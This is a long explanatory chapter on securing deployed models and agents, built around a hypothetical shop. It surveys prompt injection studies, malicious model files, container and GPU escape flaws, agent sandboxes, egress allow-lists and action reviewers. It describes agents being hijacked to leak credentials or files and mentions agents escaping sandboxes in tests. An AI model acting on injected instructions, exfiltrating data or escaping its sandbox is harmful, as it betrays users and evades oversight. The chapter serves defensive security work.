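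Later tests have found the same gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that, with one small model, the strongest fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the strongest adaptive attack succeeded 41.8% of the time.

Defences in ordinary code outside the model have held up better, though in fewer tests. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 adaptive attacks on nine setups meant to keep a model from revealing secrets. Every setup that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Application code that checked each reply before the user saw it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. If those attacks had been independent, the true leak rate would be below about 0.02%, but attempts by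 a single attacker that keeps revising its approach are not independent.

Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which checks every tool call against a fixed policy. Progent reduced the success rate of fixed attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack designed specifically against it succeeded 2.6% of the time. This is weak evidence that Progent resists adaptive attackers, because such an attacker could use the fixed attacks instead and match their 4.2% success rate. The test used one small model and one handwritten attack template, and Narisetty and colleagues leave open whether a stronger attack would work.

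Nasr and colleagues did not test CaMeL or similar defences, in which the agent plans its actions before it reads untrusted text. Most of the attacks in their scenarios were bound to fail against such defences because the attacks could not change the plan. However, these defences suit fewer tasks.

Models have also become more resistant, but the measured improvement depends on the attacker. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 4 Argon in 100 scenarios with its external safeguards switched off. When earlier Gemini models wrote the attacks, Argon resisted for 150 queries in every scenario. When Argon itself wrote them, it resisted for 150 queries in 87% of scenarios and for the full budget of 320 queries in 66%. A developer who tested Argon for 150 queries using only the earlier models as attackers would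 therefore have found no weakness. However, the attacks aimed at harmless but unrelated tool calls, which a model may be more willing to make than an obvious theft.

### Variation between identical runs

Results also vary when nothing in the test changes. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, had four language models each attack the same server 100 times, with the same instructions and control program. The server was deliberately set up with three vulnerable services. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite broke into all three in 85 runs, Claude Sonnet 4 in 61, GPT-4o-mini in 56 and the small open model qwen2.5-coder in 25. Newer models would probably do better, but their results may vary too.

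In 100 runs, GPT-4o-mini went through the stages of the attack in 98 different sequences. Someone who ran it only three times would have had an 18% chance of seeing three complete successes and a 9% chance of seeing none. Earlier studies of this kind typically reported between one and ten runs per model. Erdem recommends at least 30 runs, which still leaves a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way for a rate near 50%. With 100 runs, the margin is about 10 points.

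A fault in the test equipment can look like a property of the model, as the figure for Claude shows. Anthropic's servers were overloaded during the experiment, and the control program did not retry the failed requests, which cut short 39 runs. In an early draft of the paper, these errors were counted as safety refusals, which Erdem corrected after checking the logs. Claude broke into all three services in each of the other 61 runs, so its success rate is 61% with the interrupted runs included and 100% without them. Claude was also run at a more random setting than the other models, by mistake. The shop could make a similar error if its imitation payment software crashed during a test and the judge counted the attack as a failure because the records showed no refund.

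### Using the result to decide on a release

A release test is most useful for comparing a new version with the previous one under fixed conditions. The shop can run both assistants with the same goals, attacking model, number of attempts and sampling settings. Any gaps in the list of goals then apply to both versions. The same judge should score both, but staff need to check a sample of its verdicts on each version in case its errors differ.

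The attacking model should write new emails for each version of the assistant. If the shop replayed only the emails that fooled the old version, the new one would look safer than it is, because the shop chose those emails for their success against the old one.

The comparison also needs enough goals. If attacks achieve six of 20 goals against the old assistant and three of 20 against the new one, the difference could easily be due to chance. If they achieve 60 of 200 and 30 of 200, chance is a very unlikely explanation.

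A test can show that a system is unsafe much more easily than it can show that the system is safe. One email that obtains an unearned refund, confirmed in the simulated payment records, proves that an attacker can fool the new assistant. A thousand failed emails show only that one attacker did not achieve certain goals within a certain budget, and a better attacker may appear the following month. The shop can reasonably block a release because of a single confirmed unearned refund, but it should not remove the check against returned goods because a test found none.

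## Containers for loading and serving models

Malicious code in a model file runs as soon as the serving software loads the file, and tests of the model's answers will not reveal it. Loading and serving each model in a container makes it harder for such code to reach the shop's customer database and payment software.

### How a container restricts a process

An ordinary process on a server can read many of the machine's files, list the other processes and open network connections. Linux, which most servers run, has several features for restricting a process, and container software such as Docker applies them together.

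Namespaces give a group of processes its own view of the machine. The fraud classifier's container might hold only the serving software and the model, show only the serving software in its process list, and have a network connection only to the checkout. Control groups limit memory and processor time, so a flood of orders to the classifier cannot slow down everything else on the same machine.

Linux also divides the powers of root, the administrator account, into about 40 capabilities. One lets a process read and forge raw network traffic, and another lets it change network settings. The classifier needs neither, so its container can run without them. Another feature, seccomp, filters system calls, which are requests a program makes to the kernel, such as to open a file or start another program. Linux has more than 300 system calls, and software that loads one file and returns scores needs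 only a fraction of them.

Docker's standard settings are looser than this. They leave a container some of root's capabilities and let it connect to outside addresses. The shop should run the classifier as an ordinary user, make its files read-only, block outbound connections and keep passwords and keys out of the container. (An agent needs wider access, which makes it harder to isolate.)

A gap in these restrictions once exposed the customers of Replicate, a model-hosting company. *The risk in malicious AI models* describes how researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, uploaded a model package that let them run commands in their own container. The container had its own process list, but it shared a network with another container and kept both network capabilities described above. That second container had an open, unencrypted connection to a queue of requests from many customers. The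 researchers inserted commands into this connection and showed that they could read a request and change the model's answer. Wiz reported the flaw in January 2024, and Replicate promptly fixed it. Encrypting the connection or removing the capability to forge traffic would have blocked this attack.

### The shared kernel

All the containers on a machine send their system calls to the same kernel, which has millions of lines of code. If one of the permitted calls has a flaw, malicious code in one container may be able to take over the kernel and, through it, every other container.

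A user-space kernel, such as Google's gVisor, is an ordinary program with few privileges that intercepts a container's system calls and handles most of them itself. An attacker has to break out of this program before attacking the real kernel. But each call takes longer, and some software does not run at all. The delay hardly matters for a fraud classifier, which spends most of its time on arithmetic. If scoring an order took 50 system calls and each took two microseconds longer, the customer would wait an extra tenth of a millisecond. Programs that constantly read small files slow down much more.

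A microVM isolates workloads further by giving each one its own small kernel. A program called a hypervisor uses the processor's virtualisation features to keep these kernels apart. An attacker who takes over the kernel inside a microVM still has to get past the hypervisor, which has far fewer operations to attack than a full kernel. Each microVM needs memory for its own kernel and takes time to start, and the shop's engineers have one more kernel to keep up to date. The shop might accept these drawbacks for a file from a stranger but use a plain container for a classifier it trained itself.

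### Adding a graphics processor

The shop's fraud classifier can run on an ordinary processor, but its support assistant needs a graphics processor. To use one, a container needs access to the graphics driver, which is large and runs partly in the host's kernel. This access gives malicious code more to attack.

Sharing a card adds another risk because the card has its own memory. A driver flaw, or memory left uncleared after the previous job, could expose one customer's data to another. Some data-centre cards offer hardware partitions with separate memory, but containers that use them still share a driver. Some virtual machine software can assign a whole card to one virtual machine, which then runs its own driver. This improves isolation but is expensive if the model is idle for most of the day.

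The software that connects containers to the card has also had serious flaws. NVIDIA's Container Toolkit runs partly as root on the host, outside the container it is setting up. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes a flaw, announced in July 2025, in which this privileged part accepted settings from the container image, the package of files from which a container starts. Anyone who could get a machine to run their image could take full control of the machine, including other customers' models and data. Version 1.17.8 fixed the flaw. MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266*, the flaw's public record, includes an assessment in which the US cybersecurity agency CISA found no exploitation, but CISA made it only three days after NVIDIA's announcement.

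Two other flaws in the toolkit could let an attacker change something after it was checked but before it was used. The first affected versions up to 1.16.1 and could give a container access to the host's files, according to AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities. The second became public in July 2026, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026). Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* lists running code, gaining privileges and altering data as possible results of an attack, and 1.19.1 as the fixed version.

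After three such flaws, the shop should install updates quickly but not assume that the latest version is free of them. Wiz advises treating containers as a weak barrier and adding at least one strong one, such as virtualisation. If the assistant's container ran inside a virtual machine, an attacker who escaped the container would control only that virtual machine.

### From download to serving

Suppose the shop downloads its language model as a pickle file. Pickle is Python's own format for saving objects. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that such a file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the object. The instructions can call almost any Python function, including one that runs commands on the machine. This flexibility lets developers save unusual models without extra work, but it also lets an attacker run a program on the computer of anyone who loads the file.

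Safetensors, a format that Hugging Face released in 2022, stores only a model's parameters. The code that uses them comes from a library already on the user's machine. A Safetensors file therefore has no code to run, although its parameters can still contain a backdoor.

Many older models still come as pickle files. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found them in 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found them in only 9.3% of repositories with more than 1,000 monthly downloads, but counted only repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. New models seem to be moving away from pickle, but the figures do not show that the overall share has fallen this far, because they cover different groups.

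If the shop has to use a pickle file, it can scan the file for suspicious function calls or open it with a restricted loader, which refuses any function not on an approved list. Kellas and colleagues compared two scanners with two restricted loaders, PyTorch's own and their PickleBall. PickleBall builds its list by analysing the source code of the library that produced the model.

| Tool | Type | Malicious files missed, of 84 | Harmless files flagged or blocked, of 252 |
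|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Scanner | 9 | 16 |
| ModelTracer | Scanner | 40 | 0 |
| PyTorch's loader | Restricted loader | 0 | 95 |
| PickleBall | Restricted loader | 0 | 51 |

The loaders stopped every attack in the test but also blocked many harmless models. This problem is probably smaller in practice, because a quarter of the harmless files came from two versions of YOLO, an image-recognition library that uses unusual functions. In a sample of 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, 15.4% had a file that PyTorch's loader would refuse. Kellas and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might still evade the loaders by building an attack entirely from approved functions, although nobody had yet observed one.

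Scanners struggle to identify malicious files by function names, since harmless files often call the same functions. Qin and colleagues tested PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, and found that it caught every malicious file it could read but flagged 28.7% of the harmless ones. It could not read seven other malicious files, which were packaged in ways that machine learning software would still open. Their own scanner, DITTO, traces what a file would do without running the dangerous steps and has a language model judge the result. DITTO read all the files, missed no attacks and flagged 0.7% of the harmless files. With a smaller language model as the judge, it missed 24 of 92 malicious files, mostly obvious demonstrations that did no real damage. An attacker could also put a prompt injection in the file to mislead the judge. One such attempt failed, but a more skilful one might work.

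A publisher can digitally sign a model file with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the file has not changed since. This is safer than putting a hash on the download page, since an intruder who can replace the file may be able to replace the hash too. However, a valid signature does not mean that the file is harmless, because the publisher may be dishonest or may have signed a file that somebody had already tampered with.

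The shop can combine these measures. An engineer checks the signature and scans the file, then opens it in a microVM that has no network connection and no passwords. The engineer converts the model to Safetensors there, copies out only the new file and deletes the microVM. The assistant's container loads the converted file. Any malicious code the scanner misses runs in the microVM, where it has nothing to steal and no way to send data out. The shop's threat table lists the loss from a malicious file as $250,000, or an expected $5,000 a year. If isolation reduced the loss to $10,000, the expected yearly loss would be $200.

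A container does not protect a deployed model against evasion, model extraction through permitted queries, or poisoned data. Evasion and extraction use a connection that the container must allow. For example, a fraud classifier receives a thief's order and returns its score over the same connection that the checkout needs for legitimate orders. Poisoned training data has already shaped the model by the time the container starts.

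### Formats and settings that claim to be safe

*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) examined how five popular frameworks and five model hubs protect people who load shared models. Each framework (Keras, TensorFlow, PyTorch, scikit-learn and XGBoost) supports at least one format that can run code when loaded. Among the hubs, only Hugging Face documented its own scanning of uploaded files, while Kaggle Models, TensorFlow Hub, Keras Hub and PyTorch Hub did not. PyTorch Hub runs Python code directly from the repository a user names.

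Digregorio and colleagues looked for flaws in two tools that supported complete models and were advertised as secure. These were Keras's "safe mode" and Skops, a library for sharing scikit-learn models. Both avoid pickle and describe the model in JSON, a plain text format. But the JSON can name Python functions for the loader to call, so safety depends on how well the loader checks those names. The team found six flaws, three in each tool, and all six let a malicious file run any code.

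In Keras, the loader accepted ordinary Python functions as if they were parts of a model. The developers limited the loader to trusted modules, mainly Keras's own, but the researchers found a function within Keras that turned safe mode off. Keras also ignored safe mode, without warning, for files in an older format. Two of the three flaws in Skops arose because it checked one piece of information and used another. The third was in a feature for documenting models, which switched to an unsafe loader without warning if a file was not in the expected format. The developers of both tools have since fixed the flaws. While discussing the repairs, Google's security team told the researchers, "Loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code".

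Several weeks after the flaws became public, the team also uploaded six files that exploited them, with Hugging Face's permission. Hugging Face labelled three of the files "Unsafe" and gave one no final label. It labelled the other two "Safe" because none of its scanners supported the Skops format. It also labelled two harmless Keras models "Unsafe" because they contained a type of layer that can hold code.

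These labels matter because people rely on them. Digregorio and colleagues surveyed 53 people who had loaded or shared models and asked them to rate from 1 to 10 how comfortable they would feel running short pieces of code. With safe mode off in Keras, the average was 4.5, and 44 people worried that the model might run arbitrary code. With safe mode on, the average rose to 7.8 and only eight still worried. PyTorch's restricted setting had a smaller effect, raising the average from 5.9 to 7.0. Of the 53, 39 said they would be more comfortable if the model came from a hub with scanners, such as Hugging Face. The researchers recruited people through social media and professional contacts, so the exact figures may not apply more widely. Safe mode blocks some attacks, so some increase in comfort is reasonable, but the flaws show that the people who stopped worrying had too little reason to.

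If the shop's fraud classifier uses XGBoost, a library for decision trees, a simpler option is to save the model as JSON that contains no code. This is possible because every XGBoost model has the same basic structure and the library supplies the code.

### The fake privacy filter

A safe model format does not protect users who run a malicious program that comes with the model. In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text (The Hacker News, 2026). On 7 May, the AI security company HiddenLayer found a malicious imitation on Hugging Face named Open-OSS/privacy-filter. The repository copied OpenAI's description almost word for word but included instructions to run a script (HiddenLayer, *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"*, 2026). The script printed fake training messages and, on Windows, fetched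 a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets.

The repository reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated", since all but ten of the accounts behind the likes had usernames that matched one of two auto-generated patterns. The number of victims is therefore unknown. Hugging Face has removed the repository. HiddenLayer also found nearly identical code in six repositories that another account had uploaded two weeks earlier.

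A scan of the model's parameters would have found nothing, because the attack was in the script. The script fetched its commands from a public website, so the attacker could change them without touching the repository. An engineer at the shop could have avoided the attack by checking whether OpenAI was the publisher. A container without outbound connections would have stopped the script from fetching the malware, but only if the engineer had used one when trying out the model, not just when serving it.

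### Flaws at shared hosting services

Companies that host models for others run strangers' code. In 2024, Wiz uploaded a malicious pickle file to Hugging Face, which ran it even though its scanner could flag dangerous files. The code ran in a container that could reach an internal service providing the underlying machine's identity. Wiz used that identity to obtain secrets that could have led to other customers' models. In a separate service that built customers' applications, Wiz could overwrite other customers' container images because the internal image store did not properly limit access. Wiz recommended blocking containers from the identity service and requiring a login for the image store, and worked with Hugging Face to reduce the risks. Neither attack needed a flaw in the kernel, so a microVM with the same network access might not have stopped them.

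Wiz found a similar pattern at other providers, including, in *SAPwned*, SAP's AI service. In *Your Space is My Zone*, Gu, Pu and colleagues (2026) tested Hugging Face, Replicate and the Chinese hub ModelScope for known weaknesses in the isolation between applications and found none. But different users of the same application could share a container, its logs and its temporary files, so one user might attack the next. All three services also let applications connect to any outside address through the standard web ports, which a malicious application could use to send out users' data.

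The shop's assistant would have a similar problem if one container handled every customer's emails and kept temporary files from one email to the next. The engineers could delete the files after each email or start a fresh container for each customer.

### Quarantining the fraud classifier

Isolation can stop an intruder's code from spreading, but a shop's checkout still acts on whatever scores its fraud classifier returns. If an attacker takes over the classifier and makes it approve every stolen card, the shop has to disconnect it from the checkout. This difficulty underlies a question Siva Kumar and colleagues asked in 2020, whether containers could quarantine a compromised model that other systems depend on. Microsoft could suspend its chatbot Tay after users corrupted it, but a shop cannot suspend its checkout without losing sales.

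It needs a substitute for the classifier, such as a fallback rule that holds any order above $600, and orders above $150 from accounts less than 60 days old. The table compares this rule with the alternatives, using invented figures. The shop receives 1,000 orders a day, of which ten are fraudulent and cost $200 each if they get through. Checking each held order costs $3 in staff time, and staff catch every fraud among the held orders.

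| Response | Orders held a day | Frauds missed a day | Cost a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy classifier | 30 | 2 | $490 |
| Fallback rule | 60 | 5 | $1,180 |
| Accept every order | 0 | 10 | $2,000 |
| Hold every order | 1,000 | 0 | $3,000 |

The fallback rule costs $690 a day more than the working classifier but much less than accepting or holding every order. It should run in the checkout's code and use order records that the classifier cannot change. The shop could test the switch to this rule by turning the classifier off for an hour, which would cost about $29.

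If the checkout switches to the rule whenever the classifier stops responding, a thief may try to crash the classifier and then place orders that the rule accepts. Each switch should alert staff, and the shop could lower the rule's limits if losses rise. Restoring last month's model might work better than the rule, but only if that model is sound. A fraud ring that has poisoned the training data for six months will have affected several versions of the model.

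Quarantine also doesn't correct scores the classifier has already returned. Staff have to recheck recent orders, and the shop should keep unverified ones out of the next training set, because a fraudulent order looks legitimate until the cardholder disputes it. Before the repaired classifier goes back into service, it needs to pass the regression set and withstand a new round of attacks. Siva Kumar and colleagues saw no clear way to prove that a repaired model was free of the old weakness, and these tests can only make it less likely that the weakness remains. The shop could run the classifier alongside the fallback rule for a few days and have staff check the orders that the two classify differently.

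## Sandboxes for agents that run code and use tools

The shop's fraud classifier can work in a container connected only to the checkout. An agent has to read files, call other software and often reach the internet, and an attacker who hijacks it can use all this access without leaving the container. Suppose the shop's engineers let the support assistant run short scripts to open spreadsheets that business customers attach to emails. A hidden instruction could then make the assistant run the attacker's script as well as issue a refund.

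*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent as a confused deputy, the traditional name for a program that someone less trusted tricks into misusing its legitimate powers. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) gives an example from Claude Cowork, an agent for office work. Cowork ran in a virtual machine and could contact only approved addresses, including Anthropic's own service. An outside researcher reported that a malicious file in the user's folder could make the agent upload the user's other files to that service under the attacker's account. The network filter let the files through because the service's address was approved.

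Capable agents have also got out of their sandboxes in tests, so the systems around a sandbox need limits of their own.

### File access

An agent should be able to read only the files its task requires, to prevent leaks, and to change even fewer, to prevent tampering. The shop's assistant needs the current email, its attachments, the help pages and an empty working folder, and it only needs to write to the folder. Sandboxes for coding agents often restrict writing more tightly than reading, because a programmer's tools read files from all over the machine.

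Some files inside the working folder need protection too, because other software will run them. The code editor Zed stops its agent from writing to the folder that holds a project's version history, since a script placed there would later run outside the sandbox. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had a similar problem. Three reported flaws let a downloaded project run code before the user had agreed to trust it, because Claude Code read the project's settings as it started. It now waits for the user's consent.

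A fixed list of files may not suit every task. *AgentBouncer* (2026) describes a system in which a second language model decides whether to allow each file request by comparing it with the agent's task. This is more flexible, but an attacker may be able to mislead the second model as well.

### Egress control

Egress control limits which outside addresses a component may contact. The strictest setting allows none. An allow-list permits named addresses, and a proxy (a program that relays network traffic) blocks traffic to any other address. The proxy has to run where the agent cannot change its settings.

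Lan and colleagues tested several defences on an agent built on a small language model, Qwen2.5 7B. They put a secret in the text the model received, then asked the agent to summarise a web page that contained a hidden instruction to send the secret to an attacker. Without defences, the agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 of 480 runs. In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's final reply looked harmless, so a person who checked only the replies would have missed them. The table shows the results of 30 runs for each of the main defences.

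| Defence | Runs in which the agent reached the attacker's server |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Marks around untrusted text | 100% |
| Instruction to ignore commands in web content | 66.7% |
| Marks and instruction together | 56.7% |
| Allow-list of addresses | 0% |

The agent tried to contact the attacker in every run with the allow-list, and the proxy stopped it each time. The block was certain because the address chosen for the test was not on the list, but the result still shows that the filter works even when the model is completely fooled. A real attacker might instead use a permitted website that accepts uploads, or break into one. Filters that look for secrets in outgoing requests can be added, but they offer weaker protection. When the hidden instruction told the agent to send the secret in four pieces, the first request visibly contained sensitive data in 26.3% of runs, down from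 96.7%.

After the Cowork report, Anthropic concluded that an allow-list gives the agent access to every function at each listed address. It fixed this by adding a second proxy that passes requests to Anthropic's service only if they carry the current session's token. The shop could apply the same idea to its payment software by allowing only refund requests at that address.

Address filters can also fail because a permitted domain name can start pointing to a different machine at any moment, including one on a company's internal network. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, its coding agent, Codex, checks for this, which reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

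### Credentials

An agent cannot leak a password, key, token or other credential that never enters its sandbox. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, from October 2025, describes how the web version of Claude Code saves work to the code-hosting site GitHub. The agent holds a limited credential that works only with a proxy. The proxy checks that the agent is changing the permitted branch of the project, then adds the real GitHub credential. The cloud version of Codex instead makes secrets available while it installs software and removes them before the agent starts.

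In February 2026, a researcher on Anthropic's red team tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that, among ordinary setup steps, asked it to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude Code sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. The request was hard to recognise as an attack because it came from the model's own user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and outbound network traffic would have prevented the leak.

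When a credential has to enter the sandbox, it should be narrow and expire quickly. For each email, the shop's application could issue a token that lasts ten minutes and covers one customer's orders. A hijacked assistant could not use this token to look up another customer's address or refund their order, and a stolen copy would soon be useless. Ordinary code has to choose which customer the token covers, since a misled model might choose the wrong one.

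### Approval of consequential actions

Some permitted actions are serious enough to need a person's approval. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) sorts a coding agent's actions into three tiers. The first is reading, the second is editing and testing inside the sandbox, and the third is actions with wider effects, such as using credentials, publishing software or deleting files. Only the third tier requires approval.

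Anthropic reports that Claude Code users paid less attention to permission requests as the number grew. They approved about 93% of requests, though this rate alone does not prove carelessness, since most requests are harmless. A sandbox reduces the number of requests by letting the agent do routine work without asking. In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing cut permission requests by 84%. Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland report in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* that sandboxed agents in the code editor Cursor stopped 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. The two figures measure different things on different products, so they do not show which sandbox is better.

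OpenAI has gone further and given most of the remaining decisions to a second agent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from internal use of Codex. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them, and the other 720 would each have interrupted the user. The reviewing agent approved 713 of these and denied seven. After the denials, Codex found a safer method in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

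In tests on synthetic cases, the reviewer denied 99.3% of actions caused by prompt injection and 90.3% of those that overstepped the agent's task. Red-teamers still misled it, and Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating it as a guarantee. It also does not monitor activity inside the sandbox.

The shop's assistant issues 6,000 legitimate refunds a year. If only refunds above $200 needed staff approval, and these made up 5% of the total, staff would handle 300 requests a year at a cost of $450. Staff should see the order record itself, because a hijacked assistant could write a misleading summary.

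### Shared services

Two sandboxes are not fully separate if they share a database, message queue or login service. Wiz's researchers used such shared services to reach other customers' data at model-hosting companies. A strict policy built for coding agents in *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) therefore blocks internal addresses, the cloud service that gives out a machine's identity, and the ports through which the hosting provider controls the sandbox.

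At the shop, the assistant should not be able to write to the order records that train the fraud classifier. Otherwise an email could make the assistant relabel fraudulent orders as honest and so poison the classifier's training data. Stored memory is also effectively a shared service, because it connects one session to the next. Anthropic warns that an instruction planted there returns each time the agent starts. Handling each email in a fresh container, with no memory of earlier ones, avoids this.

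### One injected email under three arrangements

The table compares what a successful injection can achieve against the shop's assistant in three arrangements. In the first, the assistant runs directly on the shop's server with administrator privileges. In the second, it runs in a container with Docker's default network settings. The third adds a $2,000 daily cap on refunds and an allow-list containing only the mail server, the help pages, the model's server and the payment software.

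| Attacker's aim | Full access | Container alone | Container, allow-list and refund cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read other programs' files and passwords | Succeeds | Fails unless the attacker escapes | Fails unless the attacker escapes |
| Send data to an outside server | Succeeds with anything on the machine | Succeeds with anything in the container | Fails, though a reply by email can still carry data |
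| Connect to the fraud classifier | Succeeds | May succeed over the internal network | Fails |
| Obtain $80 refunds with 500 emails overnight | $40,000 | $40,000 | At most $2,000 |
| Make the assistant send a false reply | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

The container alone saves none of the refund money. The cap works if the payment software enforces it, beyond the assistant's control. But once a thief has used up the cap, honest customers' refunds have to wait for staff. The shop makes about 16 of these a day, worth roughly $1,300 at $80 each.

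The cap also doesn't stop small thefts spread over time. The 120 false refunds a year in the shop's threat table occur about once every three days and are worth far less than $2,000 each time. Only the check against returned goods stops most of them.

The reply is the hardest route to close, because the assistant's job is to answer strangers. Giving the assistant only the sender's own order record, as proposed in the shop's threat table, limits what a reply can reveal.

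### What current coding agents ship with

Coding agents have the most developed sandboxes, and most of these sandboxes rely on the operating system instead of a virtual machine. On macOS, Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Zed all use Seatbelt, a built-in feature that restricts a program and everything it starts. On Linux, they use namespaces, system-call filters or similar kernel features. The table summarises the makers' descriptions of the sandboxes that run on a user's own machine.

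| Product | Default limits on files | Default limits on the network | Going beyond the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Commands write only in the working folder | No direct access; a proxy permits approved addresses | The user approves |
| Codex | Commands write only in the workspace, with some folders protected | Off | The user or a reviewing agent approves |
| Cursor | Workspace and administrator settings apply; files the user has excluded can be unreadable | Configurable, from a short allow-list to open access | The user approves |
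| Zed | No writing outside the project or to its version history | Off | The user approves, except for the version history |

These defaults cover less than a user might assume. Anthropic notes that Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts only the commands the agent runs in a shell. Its file tools and connections to other software run outside the sandbox on the user's machine, and confining them requires running the whole program in a container or virtual machine. OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes a full-access mode for Codex that removes the file and network limits. Some users weaken the limits without choosing that mode. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of OpenAI's own staff had let Codex run any command beginning with "python" outside the sandbox.

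Betts and colleagues decided against using virtual machines in Cursor because they start too slowly and use too much memory. Sandboxes built from kernel features can be much faster. In its developers' preliminary test, one such sandbox, *Sandlock* (2026), added about 5 milliseconds at startup and did not measurably slow a database. However, these sandboxes share the host's kernel.

*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) describes a sandbox of the same name that is meant to make a microVM convenient enough for daily use on a Mac. One command starts a microVM that contains Claude Code and can read and change the current folder. It can access other files only if the user approves each one. A proxy on the host adds the user's Claude credentials to outgoing requests, so they do not remain in the microVM. The user can also block all outside traffic except to Anthropic's service.

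Prasakis did not measure how much SideKernel slows an agent or how much memory it needs, so he has not answered the objection from Cursor's engineers. His 23 tests check whether a sandbox offers a given convenience, such as pasting an image or keeping installed software after a restart. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each passed 19, and three other products passed 12. SideKernel did better at sharing files and Docker Sandboxes at controlling network access. Prasakis devised the tests and ran them on his own product, without other users. Nobody has formally reviewed SideKernel's security, and none of the tests checks whether an attacker could send files out through Anthropic's service, as happened with Cowork.

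The accompanying survey suggests why convenience matters. Of 68 people who used coding agents, 26 ran them in a sandbox, seven used to and 35 never had. The 33 who had used a sandbox complained most often about network setup and having to reinstall everything (eight mentions each). Of the 35 who had never used one, 21 had not considered it. Seven of the 35 said that their agent's built-in sandbox was enough, so some people counted as non-users had partial protection. However, a third of the respondents worked in security, and Prasakis expects use among ordinary developers to be lower.

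### The "AI Sandboxes" framework

A company that tests an agent in a sandbox may want to claim that it is safe to deploy. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) proposes a way to decide how much the test supports that claim. It treats the sandbox as an experiment with eight parts, written S = (U, E, B, C, M, I, A, R).

| Part | Meaning | In a test of the shop's assistant |
|---|---|---|
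| U | System under test | The model, its application and its tools |
| E | Environment | Imitation payment software and invented customers |
| B | Boundary | The container, allow-list and test credentials |
| C | Inputs the tester can vary | Emails, attachments and comments on help pages |
| M | Monitoring | Records of tool calls and network traffic |
| I | Means of intervention | A switch that stops all refunds |
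| A | Evidence kept | The emails, records, settings and model version |
| R | Remaining risk | Data in replies, and kinds of attack nobody tried |

Singh and colleagues then grade the evidence on up to 15 dimensions, such as containment, repeatability and the realism of the attacks. The grades are absent, weak, moderate and strong. For a claim D, let Rel(D) be the dimensions without which the claim would fail, and e(d) the grade on dimension d. The strongest support the claim can have is

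L(D) = min e(d), taken over every d in Rel(D).

Suppose the shop has strong records and strong repeatability, moderate attack tests, and no evidence about what the assistant's real credentials permit. Support for the claim that the assistant is safe on real accounts then rates as absent. Testing the credentials could change that rating, but another 10,000 test emails would not. Singh and colleagues reach the same conclusion about agents that do well in WebArena and ToolSandbox, two test environments with imitation websites and tools. High scores there support only the narrower claim that the agents can complete tasks with those tools.

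The shop can also choose a claim that does not depend on the model. To show that a hijacked assistant cannot refund more than $2,000 a day, the shop needs evidence that every refund is checked against the cap, that the count is correct and that the assistant cannot alter it. Engineers can test this by sending refund requests straight to the payment software. Singh and colleagues accept such guards if separate evidence supports them.

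The rule is useful because it stops a fatal gap from being averaged away, but it doesn't give a probability of harm, and strong grades throughout would not prove that a system is safe. The result also depends on who chooses the dimensions and assigns the grades, so a company can get a better result by leaving out a dimension on which it would score poorly. Singh and colleagues forbid such omissions. They offer worked examples but no experiment to show that different reviewers would reach the same grades.

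### Isolation against usefulness

Davidovich and colleagues tested 12 coding agents on 89 tasks, first with administrator privileges and open network access, then as an ordinary user, and finally with most system files read-only and outside traffic restricted to an allow-list of about 205 domains. Under the strictest policy, every agent's completion rate fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and its running cost rose, by 16% to 167%. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in completion rate but the largest rise in cost. In two tasks that the researchers examined with another agent, Codex with GPT-5.6 Luna, almost all the extra cost came from building tools or finding data to replace those that the policy blocked.

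Seven tasks were impossible under that policy. On the other 82, average success fell from 72.5% to 65.1%, and removing administrator powers accounted for 5.6 of the 7.4 points. Most of the drop could be predicted by checking whether the benchmark's published solution still worked under the policy. Success fell only from 73.8% to 71.8% on tasks where it did, but from 70.3% to 54.5% on tasks where it did not. A company can therefore find out which of its known procedures fail under a new policy by running them before it applies the policy to an agent. The experiment did not measure how many attacks the limits would stop.

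Loosening the limits also adds risk. An allow-list of 205 domains lets programmers work, but an agent could send data out through any of those domains that accepts uploads. The shop's assistant needs only four addresses, so strict egress control is easy. If the engineers later let it track parcels on couriers' websites, each courier becomes another source of hidden instructions and another place to send data. They could instead have ordinary code look up the parcel number and pass the assistant only the delivery date.

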